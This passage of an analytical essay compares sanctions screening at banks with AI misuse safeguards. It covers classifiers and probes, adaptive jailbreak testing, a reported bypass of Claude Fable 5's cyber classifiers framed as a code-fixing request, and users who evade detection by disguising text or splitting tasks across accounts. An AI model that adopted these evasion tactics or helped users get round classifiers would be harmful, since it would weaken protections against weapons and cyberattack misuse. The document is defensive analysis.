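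The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and together they caught more attacks than either did alone. Two separate classifiers made more similar mistakes, and combining them helped less. A second screen can help a bank in the same way, but only if it differs from the first. At Lloyds, the PEP screen caught Ovsyannikov because it used a different list.

A probe still needs labelled examples of harmful content. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to do without them by selecting individual neurons, the small units inside a model, whose activity already seemed to track harmful subjects. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on examples.

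### The final system

In the system that Anthropic settled on, a probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5 per cent of them to a separate exchange classifier. The final score for the escalated exchanges gives the probe's score a weight of 55 per cent and the classifier's 45 per cent. The table compares all four systems.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Answered all eight questions in the bounty | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
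|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to measure. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because testers found too few vulnerabilities in each of the three newer systems for a firm comparison with the older pair. Together, the three had eight in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally easy to break, a result that good would occur between 4 and 5 per cent of the time. That is reasonable evidence that reading the request and answer together helps, since all three newer systems do so. But for the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the test questions, showed testers examples of how it would grade them and raised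 the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the figures probably understate the improvement.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic's past results are a reason not to read too much into this. In a two-month test whose results it published in February 2025, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, but one team found one within a week during the public demonstration that followed. Unlike real attackers, the participants in the demonstration had an automatic grader to tell them how they were doing, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week as it would on a live service.

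The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent reduction from the 0.38 per cent it reported for the first generation. The reduction is only about a third when measured against Anthropic's own version of the older design, which it ran for *Constitutional Classifiers++* and which refused 0.073 per cent of live traffic. In the same comparison, both the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused less traffic than the final system.

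### Turning internal activity into words

A probe produces only a score for the subject it learned to detect. Researchers at Anthropic have also tried to translate a model's activations into readable sentences, using two copies of the model (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy writes a description of a set of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, which rewards descriptions that contain a lot of information about the activations.

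One of their cases suggests how this could help with disguised text. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, and led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. If activations can reveal a language before it appears in the text, they might also reveal what a code word stands for.

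The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were invented, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. A monitor could reasonably escalate a conversation because the descriptions repeatedly mentioned toxic chemicals, but it would have much weaker grounds for blocking a user because one description named a particular nerve agent.

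Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though his team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is mainly concerned with misbehaviour by the model that its written reasoning does not reveal. Users' disguised requests are a related problem, because in both cases the visible text may leave out what matters.

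### What a disguise costs the user

A disguise can also make the model's answer worse. Anthropic measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly in plain text. Under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer, it scored 32.3 and 49 per cent.

These scores make the model look more capable than it was, because someone who guessed at random among four options would get 25 per cent. A fairer measure counts only performance above that level:

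Share that survives = (score under disguise − 25) ÷ (score in plain text − 25)

This share is 7.3 ÷ 49.2, or 15 per cent, for the more damaging attack and 24 ÷ 49.2, or 49 per cent, for the other. With only 198 questions, the true share for the more damaging attack could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a quarter. But there is little doubt that one disguise did much more damage than the other. Anthropic finds this variation worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do even less damage.

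Neither attack used code words defined only in the request. Code words might degrade the model's answers less, because the model can still reason in ordinary sentences and needs to replace only a few nouns. However, a multiple-choice test may understate how much a disguise hinders someone who wants to build a weapon. They need a long series of correct steps, cannot rely on a one-in-four guess, and may not be able to tell which step is wrong. The bounty results already account for degraded answers, since an attack that got past the classifiers but produced a garbled answer did not count.

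A different spelling doesn't make a bank account less useful to a sanctioned person. Ovsyannikov's account worked as well under the spelling in his passport as it would have under the one on the sanctions list. An AI developer can accept some weakness against clumsy disguises because the answers they produce are often poor, but a bank has no such protection.

Stronger models could reduce this protection even if disguises still removed the same share of their performance. A model that scored 95 per cent on plain text and kept 49 per cent of its margin above chance on disguised text would score 59 per cent on the latter, ten points more than Opus 4 did under the milder attack.

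The share of performance that survives disguise may also rise. In Anthropic's test, the model reasoned through each problem before choosing an answer, and some of the loss in performance may have come from having to reason in an awkward form. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a 2026 model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can do most of its reasoning internally would need to disguise only the result. An exchange classifier would then have less text to read, and monitoring would depend more on probes.

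## How screens and monitors are tested, widened and repaired

A bank rarely learns from experience whether its sanctions screening works. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises British financial firms, and its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) shows that 95 per cent of those reporting automated or repeat screening had found no true match among their customers since 2022. Many probably have no sanctioned customers, but a firm that had missed one would report the same result. To find out whether the screen misses sanctioned customers, someone has to test it with names known to be on the list.

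### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses examples chosen in advance, such as listed names with one letter changed. In an adaptive test, a person or program tries to get past the system and changes tactics after each failure. Anthropic's 10,000 prepared jailbreaking prompts were a fixed test, and its bounty programmes were adaptive.

A fixed test gives every firm the same examples, so regulators and firms can compare results between firms and between years. It can also show which kinds of variation a screen misses. But the score applies only to variants like those in the test. For example, a screen that catches 95 per cent of names with one wrong letter may catch no unrelated aliases.

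A fixed test also says little about someone who can keep trying. Suppose a screen catches 95 per cent of variants and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting past a screen, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 per cent after 14 attempts and 90 per cent after 45. Someone who learned from each failure would need fewer attempts, while someone who kept making the same mistake might never succeed. A sanctioned man whose passport happens to spell his name differently makes only one attempt, so a fixed test with realistic spellings measures the risk from him fairly well.

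In an adaptive test, the testers look for the weakest point instead of measuring average performance. Getting through proves that a weakness exists, but failing shows only that they could not find one with the time, skill and tools they had. The most useful result is often how much time or money a successful attack took.

### How regulators test banks

Regulators mostly use fixed tests. FIN-FSA (2026), Finland's financial supervisor, tested 17 banks and payment companies in 2025 with two sets of names. One set copied the sanctions lists exactly. For the other, FIN-FSA altered the entries, for example by removing or replacing a letter or changing a date of birth. Most firms did well on the exact names, but four did poorly. On the altered names, FIN-FSA rated only seven firms good at customer screening and five good at transaction screening. Firms that had outsourced the maintenance of their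 software did worse on both sets.

A firm could cheat on such a test by setting its software to flag every name. The GFSC (2022), Guernsey's financial regulator, guarded against this by adding 100 clean names to 5,000 exact and 5,000 altered ones. A hundred clean names are enough to expose a firm that flags everyone, but too few to measure an ordinary false-positive rate. On average, a screen that wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean names would flag one of the hundred, and one that flags 3 per cent would flag three. Chance could easily hide that difference, which meant 20,000 alerts at the bank in the earlier invented example.

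Some firms neglect false positives without meaning to cheat. *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021), from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), covers a test of 30 institutions, some of which had pursued a high catch rate and ignored the number of false alerts. The central bank warned them that staff with too many false alerts to clear may miss the true ones.

Scores on altered names can improve a lot once regulators start testing. AML Analytics (2025), a company that runs these tests for regulators, reports average scores from two rounds of testing in South Africa. The table compares them with the global benchmarks in the Emirati review.

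| Test | Exact names | Altered names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2014 | 83.1% | 69.9% | 13.2 |
| South Africa, 2017 | 93.3% | 89.2% | 4.1 |
| Global benchmark, customer names, 2020 | 97.5% | 90.6% | 6.9 |
| Global benchmark, transactions, 2020 | 96.3% | 91.8% | 4.4 |

South African firms improved by 19 points on altered names, but also by 10 points on exact ones, so about half of the gain on altered names may have come from repairs unrelated to disguise. AML Analytics has a commercial interest in showing that testing works. Firms may also have tuned their software to the kinds of alteration they expected in the second round, which would raise their scores without helping much against other variants.

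Britain's FCA began rolling out its own testing tool in 2022, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Firms load an artificial set of names into their screening software, and the FCA examines the results. When names matched the sanctions list exactly, 90 per cent of the alerts identified the right party, compared with 75 per cent when names differed slightly, such as by a minor spelling variation. Both figures improved during the programme.

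These figures are shares of alerts, so they do not measure how many of the names the firms caught. Suppose a firm receives 100 altered names, raises alerts on 60 of them and identifies the right party in 45. Its alerts are correct 75 per cent of the time, but it has found only 45 per cent of the names. The FCA's figures therefore cannot be compared with the scores in the table.

The faults the FCA found are more informative than its averages. Some systems removed titles inconsistently or mixed them into the name. Others scored names with a title or honorific too low to trigger an alert. By default, some excluded one-word names or names containing digits. Very long names exceeded some systems' character limits and failed without an alert. In several cases, the firm had to ask its software vendor why a name had not triggered an alert.

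These faults can let a sanctioned person through even when nobody intends to evade sanctions. They also show the limits of a test that only changes letters. A bank could do well on single-letter changes and still miss a customer like Ovsyannikov, whose passport also left out his middle name.

### How long it takes to break an AI model's safeguards

AI developers and governments rely more on adaptive tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts who try to get past the safeguards of leading models. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, these experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

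The time they needed varied widely. AISI compared two models released six months apart and measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The newer model took about 40 times as long. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours, so the newer model was much better defended but could still be jailbroken within a working day.

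The 40-fold figure comes from two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful content took 10 minutes. AISI measured whether the model complied, but not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

Davies found a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. He attributes gains in resistance to the engineering work that some developers have put into safeguards.

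A newer comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the cost of an attack in dollars. It describes a program that breaks known jailbreaks into building blocks and recombines them. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks.

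For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using the same method would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

This method falls between a fixed test and an adaptive one. The program searches a huge number of combinations, but only of techniques FAR.AI already knew. An expert who can learn from partial successes does better, finding about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The caution is justified because AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

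FAR.AI's results in dollars can't be converted into AISI's results in hours, because the two organisations used different attackers and different criteria for success. But both found very large differences between models on the market at about the same time. FAR.AI also found that every weakness involved a known class of attack for which some developer already had a defence.

### The Fable 5 bypass

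Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic expected some attacks on Fable's classifiers to succeed, so it launched Fable with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model.

To set the safety margin, Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use work, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), is routine for professional testers but dangerous when attackers do it. Low-risk dual-use work includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign work includes debugging and installing security patches. The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories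 and allow everything in the last. They also block a large share of low-risk dual-use requests, and those blocked requests make up most of the margin.

The margin also works as a buffer against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets a user slightly past the point where the classifier normally blocks exposes only low-risk material, and the user needs a stronger one to reach the work that Anthropic most wants to block.

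Researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers within days. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. After the US government learned of the researchers' report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

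Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed no unique capability. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had only got into the safety margin. It warned that if governments recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

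Other sources give reasons to worry about the capabilities that the classifiers restrict. The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a Mythos-class model can turn a newly disclosed software flaw into a working exploit within hours, and sometimes minutes, when this used to take weeks. AI Frontiers argues that even a limited jailbreak is dangerous in a high-risk field, and reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

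Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because an attacker could use it on harder code that the other models could not handle. To rule that out, someone would have to use the bypass to search for the most difficult flaws Fable 5 can find. Someone could also accept the concern and still object to export controls as the remedy. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that the controls were "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose, because they kept the model from allies who were supposed to use it for cyber defence.

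Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. It blocks the specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

The new classifier, however, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99 per cent figure also comes from a fixed test, since it applies to one known technique. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to submit new jailbreaks, which makes the testing adaptive again.

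### Narrowing the biology block

A bank usually starts with the names on the sanctions list and widens its screen as it learns of new spellings. Anthropic instead started by blocking almost all biology questions, then worked out which ones it could safely allow. It saw the alternative as holding back the whole model for weeks or months.

The 7 August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent, took several weeks. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts on the new rules, which describe harmless uses in detail. It also checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Fable can now help users with questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

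Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, because useful and dangerous work can involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier can't distinguish such a project from an attempt to make a poison if the two requests are the same.

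The 85 per cent figure measures blocks that no longer happen. Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests each version of the classifier missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the update weakened security.

By the autumn, Anthropic had decided that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). On 30 November, its chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers.

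A developer therefore can't treat a classifier as finished once it works. If a new model can give an attacker more help, each miss may do more harm, even if the classifier misses no more often than before. Withholding the model avoids those misses but makes every legitimate user wait, including those whose requests no classifier would have blocked.

### Repairing one variant or the whole class

Defenders can usually block a single known variant quickly. Once the British government listed Ovsiannikov as an alias, any bank that loaded the update had that spelling. One payments firm in the FCA's review found that intermediaries were hiding that payments came from sanctioned Russian banks, and blocked those intermediaries. Anthropic had a classifier for the Amazon technique in less than three weeks. But listing one man's alias doesn't help banks catch another man who uses an unlisted spelling,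 and blocking one intermediary leaves the others open.

Covering the whole class takes much longer. South African firms took three years to raise their average score on altered names from 70 to 89 per cent. In Finland, most firms in the 2025 test still did not do well on small spelling changes, which are among the most familiar problems in sanctions screening. Anthropic had worked on constitutional classifiers for well over a year before Fable 5 and doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards in the month before launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a gap.

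The number of false positives depends on how many innocent people share the feature the defender wants to catch. A bank can lengthen a name field with almost no extra false positives, and a developer can block ciphers without affecting many ordinary users. Looser spelling rules, however, flag many innocent customers. Some of the improvement in banks' scores therefore probably came with few extra alerts, while the part due to looser matching came with more.

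Requests to fix code are especially difficult to screen. During the suspension, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that no classifier could separate offensive from defensive coding finely enough to close the gap. He thought Anthropic could either stop trying to block such requests or remove much of Fable's ability to code.

Anthropic's repair falls between these two options. The classifier blocks the known technique and Fable 5 can still write code, but it also blocks harmless requests from more programmers. Mowshowitz was right that the repair would make the model less useful to programmers, though he seems to have overestimated how much for this one technique. His argument is stronger for the whole class of techniques. Anthropic wants to allow searches for flaws that other models can find and block searches for those only Fable can find, but often nobody can know which kind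 a piece of code contains until the model has read it.

Better classifiers can reduce the burden, as the biology update did for everyday questions, but that improvement took weeks and helped least where harmless and harmful requests are most alike.

### Grading failures by severity

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks, and is setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. A developer that expects failures also needs a way to decide which ones are urgent. In June, the government and Anthropic had not agreed on one, and they reached opposite conclusions about the same bypass.

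Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
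|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
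| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but never lower. For example, a technique that works on only one piece of software would score zero for breadth, but it might reveal a critical flaw in a program that millions of companies use. The assessor could also raise the level if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another.

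A scale like this lets a developer match its response to the danger, which suits a system that will sometimes fail. If every jailbreak counted equally, a developer would have to withdraw its model over trivial ones or get used to ignoring them all. Under the draft, Anthropic would begin emergency repairs immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone was already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It could handle a narrow jailbreak in its regular retraining cycle. Sanctions regulators similarly grade banks' failures when they set penalties.

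The scale would not have settled the June dispute by itself. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass provided no capability gain, so it would be CJS-0 however easy it was to use. An official who suspected that the technique could find harder flaws would have given it a higher score. Under the draft, both sides answer the same questions, but the developer has an interest in low scores, so the result also depends on who scores the bypass and what tests they run.

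A jailbreak's level can also change while the technique stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A model that found it today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it. Discoverability tends to rise over time, because a technique can't become secret again once it leaks. As other models catch up, an unrepaired jailbreak could therefore fall to CJS-0 while more people learn how to use it.

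## What evaders do once disguised text is caught

Displacement happens when an evader switches to a different method after the old one is caught. A sanctioned businessman may stop opening accounts under variants of his name and use a company instead. An AI user whose code words no longer work may split the job into requests that need no disguise.

The spread of a new method doesn't prove that evaders were displaced from an old one. They may have used both all along, or investigators may have only just started looking for the new one. The evidence is stronger when someone blocks the old method and the same people then turn up using a new one.

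### Companies that no name matcher can find

Suppose Harbour Lane Trading, an invented company outside the United States, has two owners on the US sanctions list. One holds 30 per cent of the shares and the other 25 per cent. Even a perfect name matcher would find no match, because the company isn't on the list, but a US bank that paid it could still break the law.

OFAC's 50 percent rule adds together the holdings of all blocked persons. The two owners have 55 per cent between them, so the company is blocked. Under the British rule, their shareholdings alone would not be enough unless the two were acting together, because neither holds more than half.

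The US rule also applies down a chain of companies. In one of OFAC's examples, a blocked person owns 50 per cent of Entity A, which owns 50 per cent of Entity B. OFAC treats A's whole stake as the blocked person's, so B is blocked too, even though the person's economic share in B is only 25 per cent. If Harbour Lane owned half of another company, that company would also be blocked, although the two listed owners' combined economic share in it would be only 27.5 per cent.

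A fixed percentage gives owners a figure to get below. The table shows what happens if the second owner gives up 6 per cent.

| Who holds the shares | Listed owners' total | Under the US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Listed owners hold 30% and 25% | 55% | Blocked |
| Second owner has genuinely sold 6% to a stranger | 49% | Not blocked |
| Second owner's nephew holds the 6% on his behalf | 49% on paper, 55% in substance | Blocked |

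The nephew's shares count because a blocked person who gives up property only on paper still has an interest in it. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) lists warning signs, such as a transfer to a relative, an unreasonable price or a date close to the owner's listing. In one case, the Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each benefiting one of his minor children. In another, a company sanctioned for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name with new nominal owners and continued its business. The second case is displacement in the strict sense because the company reorganized after it was listed.

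These cases show that the route exists, and OFAC has seen "numerous instances" of it, but the cases don't show how many owners took it because a bank had caught their names, or how often it worked.

Catching such transfers also makes compliance harder for honest firms. The law firm Davis Polk argues that the guidance erodes the "bright line" between owning a company and controlling it. A bank with reliable ownership records can add up percentages, but it needs much more information to judge whether a nephew is acting for his uncle. Penalties can be large. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment through a nephew it knew to be his proxy, and for failing to comply with a subpoena.

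### Ships that take another ship's number

Ships change names and flags much more easily than people change identities. FinCrime Institute's *Vessel Screening* describes a tanker that the US sanctioned as NS Champion, the EU as Kotlas and the UK as Otla. Only its International Maritime Organization (IMO) number stayed the same. A ship is supposed to keep this number for life, and nobody reassigns it after the ship is scrapped. Screeners therefore search for the number as well as the name.

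Some operators now falsify the IMO number too. Lloyd's List's *From zombie tankers to fake IMO numbers* traces the supertanker Macho Queen, which the US sanctioned on 21 August 2025. The ship stopped broadcasting its IMO number after 22 August. Five weeks later it reappeared as Lavin, using the number of a tanker scrapped in 2018, and in October it unloaded Iranian crude at a Chinese port under that identity. This is unusually clear evidence of displacement, because the same ship changed its method soon after the US sanctioned it. Another sanctioned tanker, Tia, took a number that doesn't exist in the IMO's database.

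Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* counts 46 scrapped tankers whose identification numbers were in use in 2025, up from 19 a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from closer searching. The practice remains uncommon compared with the 1,674 ships that, according to FinCrime Institute, were under US, EU or British sanctions related to Russia by April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Zombie Ship Shows US Targeting Darkest Corner of Oil Fleet* (2025) describes the practice as an occasional tactic.

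Ships' flags provide evidence of displacement on a larger scale. OFAC's *Guidance for Shipping and Maritime Stakeholders* (April 2025) warned about ships that repeatedly change their registration. OFAC's *Iranian Shadow Fleet Reliance on False Flags for Sanctions Evasion* (2026) reports that operators have since relied increasingly on false flags, claiming a country's flag without a valid registration there. The earlier guidance already described false flags, so operators seem to have turned more to a method they already knew. OFAC doesn't say how many switched.

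One network registered ships legitimately for countries including Dominica, Guyana, Eswatini and Nicaragua, until those countries cut ties with it over corruption and its service to sanctioned trade. In several cases it kept issuing flags long after the country had publicly denounced them as fraudulent.

The IMO's database listed 587 ships with false flags in November 2026, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). The IMO adds ships as it receives reports, so better reporting may explain part of the rise. Not every listed ship is evading sanctions.

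False flags create a new risk for the operator, because under the law of the sea a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. On 1 December 2026, EU forces in the Arabian Sea boarded the sanctioned tanker Soufia 1 and confirmed that it was stateless.

This danger may already have led evaders to change methods again. The British navy seized a tanker carrying Russian oil in the English Channel in June 2026, and British authorities are trying to prove that it was sailing under a false flag. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) cites a finding by the maritime company Windward that no tanker with a false flag loaded Russian oil in the two months before September. If Windward is right, operators in that trade stopped using false flags once the flags became a reason for seizure. But this is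 one company's count over a short period, and it doesn't measure how much oil moved on other ships instead.

### What a false ship identity gives away

The false identities also left contradictions that investigators could find. At one point Macho Queen broadcast a radio identification number associated with Mali, a landlocked country. It then switched to a number that another tanker had started using two days earlier. gCaptain reports that images of four ships using scrapped tankers' identities showed decks that differed in shape, layout and colour from those in old photographs of the originals. Laboratories can test a cargo for chemical signatures unique to Iranian oil fields.

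A working tanker using a scrapped ship's identification number is much harder to explain innocently than an unusual spelling of a name. OFAC likewise calls a falsely claimed flag a strong indicator that a ship is sanctioned or doing sanctionable business.

Someone still has to notice in time. Macho Queen delivered its cargo before Lloyd's List published the ship's history. Honest businesses also have more to check. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) reports that marine fuel suppliers can no longer rely on a ship's registration certificate, and risk sanctions if they supply a ship on a sanctions list.

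### Spreading the work over requests and accounts

An AI user can give up on disguise, ask several questions that each look ordinary, and combine the answers without the model's help. An exchange classifier can catch fragments that the model reassembles within a conversation, but no monitor can read what the user puts together outside it. Any one defender also sees less as the user spreads the questions more widely.

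| Where the work takes place | Who could notice the pattern |
|---|---|
| Several requests in one conversation | A monitor that reads the whole conversation |
| Several conversations on one account | The developer, if it keeps and compares them |
| Several accounts with one developer | The developer, if it can link the accounts |
| Accounts with several developers | Developers that share information |
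| A model on the user's own computer | No developer |

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had split an espionage campaign into small tasks that each seemed harmless, and had told Claude that they were doing defensive testing. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning the accounts of a Russian-speaking malware developer who abandoned each account after using it for one conversation about one improvement to the code.

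These cases are evidence that people spread their work, but weaker evidence of displacement, because neither establishes that the users first tried disguised text and changed tactics because a classifier caught it. There is even less evidence about people who divide a project between competing developers, since each company sees only its own part.

The response is to judge accounts and patterns of use as well as single messages. Anthropic lists retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among Fable 5's defences, and OpenAI searches across conversations for the same reason. An invented example shows what this adds. Suppose one account in a million belongs to someone planning a biological weapon. Five questions matter to the plan, and each comes up on 60 per cent of planners' accounts and 10 per cent of everyone else's. A single one of these questions makes it six times as likely that the account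 belongs to a planner. If the questions are independent, all five together multiply the odds by:

6⁵ = 7,776

The odds rise from one in a million to about 1 in 130. That is a good reason to have a person look at the account rather than ban it automatically, since the user is still almost certainly innocent. The true odds are probably lower, because the questions aren't independent. A scientist who studies the relevant disease might have reason to ask all five.

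If a planner asks each of the five questions from a different account, the odds for each account are only six in a million. The developer has to work out that the accounts belong to one person before it can add up the evidence. This is entity resolution again, and as with bank records, a wrong link would add a stranger's questions to an innocent user's file.

### Looser safeguards for verified users

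Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research. The pattern of a user's questions is often not enough to tell whether they are a scientist or imitating one, so one answer is to find out who they are.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with safeguards that permit more biological work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar program for security professionals, who can apply for one of three access tiers based on their job.

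In the invented example, the same five questions would be less alarming if a verified vaccine researcher asked them, because most vaccine researchers who ask them have a good reason. Verification therefore lets a developer keep strict safeguards for the public without blocking all professional work.

A genuine credential doesn't establish what its holder intends, though. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases, all involving scientists. Research that could support a weapon may have another purpose, so the cases don't prove that the scientists meant harm, but they show that a developer needs to keep monitoring people after confirming their profession.

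Developers also have much less experience checking identity than banks, which normally see a customer's documents before opening an account. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. The government's order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so knowing where users were would not have been enough. Checking for a security qualification wouldn't have worked either, because it doesn't show the holder's citizenship.

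Access was easier to restore for known organisations. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, five days before ordinary users got back the more heavily guarded Fable 5.

Wider identity checks would have made a selective suspension possible, but they have costs:

- **Privacy.** The developer would hold identity documents alongside a record of what each person asked. A leak could reveal a named person's medical worries or unpublished research.
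- **Exclusion.** An independent researcher, a student or someone at a small laboratory in a poor country may do legitimate work without the affiliation or paperwork that a programme expects.
- **Stolen or borrowed credentials.** A thief who takes over a verified account also gets its looser safeguards. A verified user can lend an account to a colleague, much as a listed owner can put shares in a nephew's name.

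The size of these drawbacks is still uncertain because the programmes are new. Developers can reduce the last one by continuing to monitor verified accounts and by giving each only the access its user's work requires. For example, if a toxicologist's account is suddenly used to write exploits, that is worth investigating whether or not the toxicologist is the one using it.

### Models with no monitor

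Someone who can't get past a developer's monitor may choose a model that doesn't have one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. A user who runs it on their own hardware sends the developer no requests to monitor and has no account the developer could suspend. A company that hosts the model for others can still monitor its own customers.

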